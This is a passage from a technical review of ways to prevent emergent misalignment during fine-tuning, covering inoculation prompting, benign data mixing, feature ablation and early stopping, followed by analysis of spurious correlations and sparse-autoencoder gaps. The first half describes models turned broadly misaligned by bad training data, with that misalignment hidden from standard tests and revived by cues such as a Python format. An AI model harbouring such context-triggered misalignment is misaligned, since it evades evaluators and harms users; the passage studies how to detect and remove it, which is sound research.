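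- When GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, the exact inoculation prompt produced 11.6% misaligned answers, compared with 21.6% when it trained on another model's answers. Harmless and opposite prompts no longer triggered any.
- When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on another model's answers together with their reasoning, the rate under the exact prompt was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning. But it was already down to 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning text from the same data, so most of the improvement had another cause.

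These differences probably make conditional misalignment less of a problem in production, but nobody has tested this under full reinforcement learning. The 75–90% figure also comes from tests without the inoculation prompt, which could have missed conditional misalignment.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid accidental triggers by inventing a token with no everyday meaning. Before fine-tuning, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents that describe the token as the mark of a setting where misbehavior is allowed. Broad misalignment fell from 41% to 17%, but ordinary inoculation prompting did about as well with much less effort. The result also didn't replicate reliably in smaller and larger models, and prompts resembling the training prompts still produced misalignment without the token.

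### Supplying the missing combination

If conditional misalignment is a spurious correlation, examples that break the correlation should reduce the misalignment. In the two-feature example, adding one correctly labelled male nurse was enough to break it. For conditional misalignment, the missing example is a good answer in the context where the data otherwise has only bad answers.

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) makes training examples automatically. It takes an opening sentence from a fine-tuning prompt, such as a remark about security alerts on a laptop, and attaches it to an unrelated request from a set of benign conversations, keeping the request's original good answer. The method needs no labels, no second model and no knowledge of what is wrong with the data.

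They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad security, legal or medical advice, adding benign examples equal to 20% of the data. They then tested the models by putting a sentence about the same domain before each general question. The table gives the percentage of coherent answers that were misaligned, over three training runs.

| Benign data added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
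| Ordinary benign examples | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Half are copies with no added sentence | 22.1 | 39.8 | 59.1 |
| Half are copies with a sentence from everyday chat | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| Half are copies with a sentence from the fine-tuning data | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

Without the domain sentence, ordinary benign examples had already lowered misalignment to 1.9–5.6%, so the standard test would again have missed most of the problem. The models still gave bad advice when asked directly about the trained domain, which means they had learned the narrow task. (A real developer would rarely want that, but it rules out the explanation that the benign data simply prevented learning.)

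Everyday sentences provided about three-quarters of the improvement over plain copies. This is useful because copying sentences from a customer's data means training on any personal details in them a second time.

When Mai and Kaczér read the remaining misaligned answers, they found that in most of them the model had responded to the added sentence instead of the question, giving bad advice on a topic the user had only mentioned. They tested the method mainly on one small model. The method covers only contexts that appear in the fine-tuning prompts, so it would not protect against a Python format, for instance, unless some prompts contained one.

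The method takes little effort because the answer to a general request rarely depends on the sentence before the request, so one good answer can be reused in many contexts. No comparable method can produce a COVID-positive X-ray from a hospital that supplied only negative ones.

Some datasets contain a few clean examples that can serve the same purpose. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied data where most answers show both a wanted and an unwanted trait, such as answering in French but in capital letters. They assumed that 5% of the examples showed only the wanted trait. They repeated these clean examples to make up a quarter of training, paired them with varied ordinary prompts, and used the inoculation prompt on everything else.

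Across six pairs of traits, this reduced the unwanted trait more than inoculating every example and, on average, preserved more of the wanted one. Repeating the 5% worked about as well as having 25% or 50% clean examples without repetition. Treating a mixed example as clean made the unwanted trait appear more often, while inoculating a clean example did little harm, so developers should repeat only examples they are sure are clean. The method cannot be used without some clean examples to repeat.

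### The missing test of ablated models

Dubiński and colleagues did not test feature ablation. They also left out preventative steering and the penalty on changes to a model's outputs.

In the closest work, *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) train one LoRA to produce the unwanted trait, keep it attached and frozen while a second LoRA learns the task, then discard the first. They compared this approach with CAFT and three other methods on nine combinations of traits. On average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one, though the confidence intervals were wide. CAFT did slightly better than inoculation prompting on three traits that a prompt couldn't reliably bring out.

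They also tested whether prompts that resembled or contradicted the inoculation prompt would restore the unwanted trait. Inoculation prompting left many strong triggers, but the simplest version of their adapter left far fewer. Their main comparison of triggers doesn't cover CAFT, which has no inoculation prompt to imitate. A fair test of CAFT would use cues from the training data, such as the Python format.

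Neither CAFT nor GRASP seems to have been tested on prompts that resemble the training data. A model trained on insecure code with GRASP gave no misaligned answers in 800. But GPT-4o also gave none on the standard questions after training on a mixture with 10% insecure code, and it was still misaligned under the Python format. GRASP's result is more impressive because all its training examples were insecure code, but it doesn't show whether the misalignment is gone or only hidden.

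Ablation may do better because CAFT's block applies in every context, so the model can't lower its training loss by using the persona direction only for coding prompts. Adding benign data doesn't block that direction on the insecure examples. However, when misalignment returned in longer runs of BLOCK-EM, Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had routed around the penalized latents through earlier parts of the network. Such a route could easily depend on the context.

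Researchers could find out cheaply by adding a Python-format prompt to the tests they already run.

### Stopping before misalignment appears

Early stopping changes neither the data nor the features. It works when a model learns the task before it becomes misaligned, as Schreiber and Goldstein found in most of their affected models trained on insecure code. For example, by step 8 of 40, the last checkpoint before misalignment became significant, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task in one run and all of it in another.

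Early stopping is least useful when the flaw is close to the task. For example, it failed on reckless medical advice. All 12 models trained on this data became misaligned, at 38.6% progress on average, compared with 93% for code. No checkpoint avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Early stopping failed partly because the test covered harm and safety, which the medical data directly concerned.

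Early stopping can leave hidden misalignment. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as a version trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained misaligned model.

Schreiber and Goldstein list early stopping as compatible with closed models, but they couldn't use it on GPT-4o because OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the finished model. Instead, they lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. They tried only one setting, so a better one may exist.

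### Cost and access

| Remedy | What developers must supply | Access needed | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | A test that detects the misalignment | Saved checkpoints | Testing several checkpoints |
| Inoculation prompting | A prompt that brings out the unwanted trait | Training prompts | Almost none |
| Interleaved benign data | Good answers to ordinary requests | Training data | More training examples |
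| ContextLift | Good answers to ordinary requests | Training data | Same as interleaving |
| CAFT | A judgement about which directions to block | Weights and activations | Finding the directions, often with an SAE |
| GRASP | Preferably a check of the directions it finds | Weights and gradients | A second fine-tune |

Interleaving can require more extra data than the final proportions suggest. Tagade and colleagues point out that if benign examples make up a third of the final dataset, developers have enlarged the original dataset by 50%.

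The need for access to the model's activations is a serious obstacle for a company that fine-tunes someone else's model through an online service, because it usually can't read or change them. This matters much less to the model's developer, who already has the weights. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also released the latents they identified, so others working with the same model can skip the search.

Most developers should probably first try the methods that need fewer resources and test them with prompts that resemble the training data. If misalignment still appears in those tests, ContextLift or a few clean examples may remove it. Ablation becomes more attractive when nobody can supply the missing combination, or when no prompt reliably brings out the trait.

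Current practice also favors methods that don't require looking inside the model. Dubiński and colleagues describe benign data mixing, later alignment training and inoculation prompting as parts of realistic training pipelines, and say that preventative steering and output penalties are not common in production. Anthropic has reported using inoculation prompting for Claude. No developer seems to have reported using feature ablation in production.

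## When the data lack something, not just mislead

Ablation only works if removing what misleads the model is enough for it to do its task properly. It can make training use information that went unused because the model relied on a shortcut, but it adds no information, so it cannot make up for cases the data don't cover.

### An unfamiliar group in the two-feature example

In the two-feature example, $x_1$ is the profession signal and $x_2$ is gender. Suppose some male nurses work in a specialty whose vocabulary never appears in the training biographies. Their profession signal is 0, so their activation is $(0, -2)$. A classifier trained with gender zeroed has weights $(1, 0)$ and outputs 0 for them. Refitting it on the same biographies can't change that output, because zeroing gender makes their input $(0, 0)$, which gives 0 under any weights. An adjustable constant could move the output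 away from 0, but it would do the same for a professor with unfamiliar vocabulary.

The remedy depends on whether the language model represents the specialty. Suppose it does, with a third coordinate, $x_3$, that is 1 when a biography contains the specialty's vocabulary and 0 otherwise. $x_3$ is 0 in every training biography, so its weight $w_3$ gets no gradient and stays at 0. If researchers add one labelled nurse from the specialty, with gender still blocked, the new input is $(0, 0, 1)$ and training sets $w_3 = 1$, so the language model doesn't have to change.

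If the language model has no such coordinate, blocking gender turns the added nurse into $(0, 0, 0)$, and no weights can fit his label. Unblocking gender makes things worse. The training examples then require $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$ and $-2w_2 = 1$, so $w = (2, -\tfrac12)$ on the first two coordinates. The classifier labels the added nurse correctly by using his gender, but it also labels every male professor with unfamiliar vocabulary as a nurse.

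| What the language model represents | Male nurse's activation | Output with gender blocked | Output after adding one such nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual profession signal | (1, −2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| The specialty, which the classifier doesn't read | (0, −2, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | (0, −2, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Only the nurse in the top row benefits from ablation alone.

### Which groups need their own examples

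The real biographies mostly resemble the top row. With refitting, SHIFT came within 2.9 points of the oracle's worst-group accuracy without changing the language model. The language model must therefore already have contained the features for recognizing male nurses.

Counting a group's examples does not always show how much a model's accuracy on that group depends on them. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence by training a model on a random part of a dataset, then refitting its last layer on sets of a fixed size in which the group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. On chest X-rays, the refitted model did equally well on older patients whether or not the refitting data included any. On skin images from several sources, it was almost 10% less accurate on one source if the refitting data left that source out.

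Because only the last layer changed, both versions of the skin classifier had the same features available. The information needed for the missing source was in the network, but the last layer had to see examples from that source to use it. (The network had already seen every group in its initial training, so these experiments don't cover features it never learned.)

A test with handwritten digits separates the two outcomes more clearly. The researchers colored the digits red or green and trained a network to tell even numbers from odd ones. Refitting the last layer without digits of one color barely affected accuracy on that color, but refitting it without the digits on one side of five sharply lowered accuracy on those digits. Group size and initial accuracy don't explain the difference, because the groups were equally common in the initial training and the network was equally accurate on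 them.

Alloula and colleagues' explanation is that a group needs its own examples if the network represents it differently from other groups with the same label. They measure this by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two groups assign to any one event. It is 0 if the groups' activations have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for each label, then for two last layers with accuracies $\mathrm{Acc}'$ and $\mathrm{Acc}''$,

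$$|\mathrm{Acc}'(a) - \mathrm{Acc}''(a)| \leq 2\varepsilon + |\mathrm{Acc}' - \mathrm{Acc}''|$$

for any group $a$. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and equal overall accuracy, the choice of training examples can change a group's accuracy by at most 6 points. This requires the groups to have the same mix of labels, or an accuracy that averages over the labels. Otherwise, a classifier that always answers "nurse" and one that always answers "professor" could be equally accurate overall and far apart on a group made up mostly of nurses.

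The measured distances correlated with how much each group depended on its own examples, but a group's share of the initial data did not. For instance, patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the initial X-ray data, yet adding more of them during refitting didn't help. In two large chest X-ray models, balancing the data by gender or race made little difference, while balancing it by imaging procedure or view raised average group accuracy by two or three points.

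Penalizing the distance between groups during the initial training reduced that distance by about 13% and lowered the slope measuring dependence on the group's own examples from 0.01 to zero. Ablating a group feature also brings groups closer together, so it might sometimes help a classifier apply what it learned from one group to another. But the effect in this experiment was very small, and the distance often reflects a difference the task needs. For example, a network can't tell even digits from odd ones if it represents 6 and 3 the same way.

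### Features the model never learned

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model is first trained on a subject only after pretraining. It analyzes a two-layer linear network trained in turn on a general task, a specialized task and an unrelated later task. If general training never involves the features that matter only for the specialized task, those features start specialized training at zero and stay there.

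The reason is visible in a single feature. Let the two layers have weights $a$ and $b$ for it, so that its contribution is $abx$, and let the right value of $ab$ be $\beta$. For inputs with an average square of 1, the loss is $(\beta - ab)^2$ and its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -2b(\beta - ab), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -2a(\beta - ab).$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0, both gradients are also 0, no matter how many specialized examples the researchers supply. By contrast, the one-layer classifier above learned $x_3$ from a single example of a nurse.

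The result depends on strong assumptions. The three tasks must share the same underlying directions and differ only in how strong each direction is. The general and later tasks must never activate the specialized features, and the loss must be squared error. Most importantly, the analysis of specialized training starts those features at exactly zero, although general training only leaves them close to zero.

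That last assumption does a lot of the work. If $a$ and $b$ start equal and slightly above zero, with product $p_0$, the time to reach half of $\beta$ under very small steps is

$$t = \frac{1}{4\beta}\ln\!\left(\frac{\beta}{p_0} - 1\right).$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is 1.15 for $p_0 = 0.01$ and 3.45 for $p_0 = 10^{-6}$, so a starting value 10,000 times smaller only triples the time needed. A nearly absent feature is therefore slow to learn, but it can still be learned with enough data and training.

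Two other assumptions conflict. One makes each specialized feature less than half as strong as certain shared features are in the specialized task. The other makes it stronger than those shared features in the mixed dataset. Mixing weakens the specialized feature at least as much as it weakens the shared ones, so the two assumptions can't both hold. The conflict undermines the paper's account of which features mixed training learns first, but the argument about features that start at exactly zero doesn't use either assumption.

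The paper's language-model experiments support a weaker conclusion than the theorem. Feng and colleagues pretrained models with 135 million parameters on general web text, trained them on text about music until they stopped improving, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Some models' pretraining data also included part of the music data. After the music training, all the models had nearly the same loss on music, so those without early exposure had clearly learned the subject. After the chemistry training, the models with early exposure retained more of what they had learned about music. Experiments with billion-parameter models and with instruction data gave similar results.

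The researchers propose that models without early exposure to the music data fit it by adjusting features they also use elsewhere, and that later training adjusts those features back. The experiments measured only losses, so they don't confirm this explanation. They do suggest that when fine-tuning teaches a model something its earlier data lacked, the model may lose it if somebody fine-tunes it again. When the researchers fixed the total amount of music data, moving some of it into pretraining made the model worse at music immediately after the music training but better at retaining it later.

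### Removing surplus features and adding missing ones

Repairing the data can make a model learn a feature that ablation never would. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) construct an example in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* for machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data.

In one example, a shortcut predicts the label everywhere. The product of two other inputs agrees with the label in most of the data but has the opposite sign in a small group. The researchers scale the inputs so that the two groups' contributions cancel. If the small group is 10% of the data, for instance, the contributions are $0.9 \times 0.1$ and $-0.1 \times 0.9$. A small quadratic network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. If the researchers delete the small group and retrain the network, it learns the product, and the shortcut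 becomes negligible in comparison. This happens however small the deleted group is.

Blocking the shortcut in the first network would leave it with nothing else to use. Blocking it throughout training on the full data wouldn't help either, because the two parts still cancel and the network starts with an output of 0 and no gradient for learning the product. This network can learn the product only if the data are changed.

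Dolgova and colleagues then compared removing and adding features in a real image classifier. They trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images, and used eight unlearning methods to remove 20 of its 100 classes. As a reference, they retrained the network from scratch without those classes. They then froze each network's features and trained a new last layer to recognize flowers. The retrained network reached 90.3% accuracy and the original 89.7%, but a network treated with the unlearning method SalUn reached only 80.4%.

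To find the reason, they compared the main patterns of activity in the unlearned and retrained networks. Ablation subtracted patterns found only in the unlearned network, while injection copied over patterns found only in the retrained network, adding them as extra coordinates that the new last layer could read.

- Injection alone recovered most of SalUn's lost accuracy on flowers and on a similar task with pets. Adding the same number of random patterns did not.
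- Ablation and injection together were tested on relearning, in which the new last layer trained on the remaining classes and half of the deleted examples. For SalUn, the combination moved behavior much closer to that of the retrained network.
- Ablation with random patterns in place of the missing ones also helped SalUn on relearning, but less. For another method, AMUN, it made the difference from the retrained network larger, while ablation with the right patterns reduced it.

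No experiment used ablation alone. The random patterns come close, because the researchers computed them from the unlearned network's own activations and they contain nothing new. But they could restore some of what the ablation had removed.

These results fit the example with the unfamiliar nurses. When the network lacked a useful feature, adding it helped, and removing surplus features was not a substitute. But the injected features came from a second network that had already learned them from suitable data, so injection is a good way to show what is missing but of little use to a developer who has no such network.

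### Rare concepts in sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoders people use to choose features have a similar gap. A sparse autoencoder has a limited number of latents, and training allocates them where they reduce error the most. A latent for a feature of strength $s$ that appears in a fraction $p$ of tokens lowers the average squared error by about $ps^2$. For a feature of strength 3 that appears once in a million tokens, the reduction is about $9 \times 10^{-6}$. For a feature of strength 1 that appears once in a thousand, it is about $10^{-3}$, more than 100 times as large, so the weaker but more common feature is far more likely to get a latent.

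A group that is rare in the classifier's data is often rare in the autoencoder's data too. Features for that group may then be missing from the list a person reads, even though the language model has them.

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, show how large this gap can be. Their autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, trained on educational web pages, explained 72% of the variance in activations on general text, 57% on chemistry and 46% on Russian. They then trained a small second autoencoder, with 1,024 latents, only on what the first had failed to reconstruct. Together the two explained 72% on chemistry and 73% on Russian, and results on general text changed by less than 1%. The language model's weights did not change, so the model must already have represented what the second autoencoder found.

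*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) takes the simpler approach of training autoencoders only on medical text. Their latents were more specific and easier to interpret than the medical latents in a general-purpose set.

*Decoding Dark Matter* tested whether specialized autoencoders improve SHIFT. The researchers used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text from the Pile and trained the general autoencoders further on it. The number of latents active on the task rose from 602 to 908.

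| Autoencoders | Worst group after ablation (%) | Worst group after refitting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0 | 89.0 |
| Specialized | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| General, cut to an eighth of the latents | 48.6 | 57.1 |
| Specialized, cut to an eighth of the latents | 78.8 | 88.5 |

The improvement in the full-sized dictionaries is hard to interpret because the latents may have been chosen in different ways. The general dictionary's figures exactly match those in the original SHIFT experiment, so they may come from that paper, where people chose the latents. For the specialized dictionary, the researchers chose the latents by their effect on the balanced set. Refitting also removed nearly all of the improvement.

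The smaller dictionaries are a better test of missing latents. Refitting couldn't fix the general dictionary because too much of the gender signal had no latent to ablate. Specialized training recovered most of what was missing. But gender is a common concept that the researchers made hard to find by deleting latents, so the experiment doesn't show that five examples would be enough to find a truly rare feature. The method also needs at least some text from the group to start with.

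If the dictionary has no latent for a feature that the language model represents, SHIFT still passes the feature to the classifier through the error term, while CircuitLasso does not. With either method, a person reading the list of latents can't tell whether a missing feature is absent from the language model or only from the dictionary.

If the dictionary does have latents for the missing material, researchers can use them to find which examples to add. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) list the task-related latents that a broad reference dataset activates and check which of them the training set also activates. If the reference set activates 200 latents and the training set activates 120 of them, coverage is 0.6 and 80 latents are missing. A language model then writes examples for each missing latent, and the researchers keep those that activate it.

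Generating examples to cover the missing latents raised the area under the precision–recall curve for detecting toxic requests from 39.0 to 62.6, compared with 58.8 for the best alternative way of generating data. Another experiment in the paper starts from the same baseline but reaches only 49.1, perhaps because it used fewer examples per latent. With the number of new examples fixed at 200, covering more of the missing latents still improved the result. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), examples written for specific safety latents covered 99.74% of them, whereas sampling existing safety text covered the rare ones only slowly. Neither method can detect a concept that has no latent.

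### Checks for telling the situations apart

The most direct check is to fit two linear classifiers to the same frozen activations, with the spurious feature ablated in both. One trains on the original data, and the other on a few labelled examples from the group in question, covering every label. Both then classify new examples from that group.

| Trained on the original data | Trained on the group | Likely explanation |
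|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Only the correlation was bad, so ablation should be enough |
| Fails | Works | The model has the feature, but the classifier needs examples to read it |
| Fails | Fails | The model lacks the feature, at least in that layer |

A linear classifier can miss a feature that the model has because the feature is in another layer or is encoded nonlinearly, so developers should try several layers and a small nonlinear classifier before concluding that the feature is missing. A classifier can also succeed by learning a new shortcut from its few training examples. If the activations have more dimensions than there are examples, it can fit almost any labels, so developers should judge it only by its accuracy on new examples.

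Last-layer retraining on balanced data can serve the same purpose because, as Hill and colleagues point out, it depends on features the network has already learned. If retraining raises the group's accuracy, the network had already learned the intended feature.

The distance that Alloula and colleagues use can show which groups to check first. Small samples make groups look further apart than they are, so developers should compare this distance with the distance between random splits of the same size. The smallest group in the skin data, for example, had only 60 images. A large distance suggests that a group needs its own examples, but it doesn't show whether the model has the features needed to interpret them.

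Two other checks need only unlabelled text. The first compares how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations for each group. If it does much worse on one group, a second autoencoder trained on the errors may reveal latents missing from the list. The second measures the pretrained model's loss on the group's text. In a 7-billion-parameter model, Feng and colleagues found that examples with a low loss before post-training were about four times less prone to forgetting than unfamiliar ones, even when the post-trained model did equally well on both. A high loss suggests that features may be missing, though ordinary text can also be hard to predict for other reasons.

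Measuring the result requires a separate test set with the same number of examples for each combination of label and group. For professors and nurses, that means four subsets of equal size. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both the lowest group accuracy and the average across groups. It also shows that the training set doesn't need the same balance. In the paper's theoretical model, balanced training gave an average accuracy of 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixtures tried reached at least 91.8%. But the intended feature is equally strong in every group in that theoretical model, so the result doesn't apply to a group that a trained model represents poorly or not at all.

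The number of test examples needed depends on how small a difference developers want to detect. If the true accuracy is $p$, a group of $n$ examples gives a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 25 examples per group, the margin of error is about 12 points at 90% accuracy and 20 points at 50%, so 25 are enough to tell a working classifier from random guessing. With 100 examples per group, the margin at 90% accuracy is 6 points, and developers would usually detect a difference as large as SHIFT's gain from refitting (76.0% to 89.0%). Detecting the remaining 2.9-point difference between refitted SHIFT and the oracle would take about 800 examples per group, or fewer if developers compare the two classifiers' answers on the same people.

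When test samples are small, the lowest measured group accuracy also underestimates the true lowest accuracy on average. If four groups each have a true accuracy of 90% and 100 test examples, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 87%.
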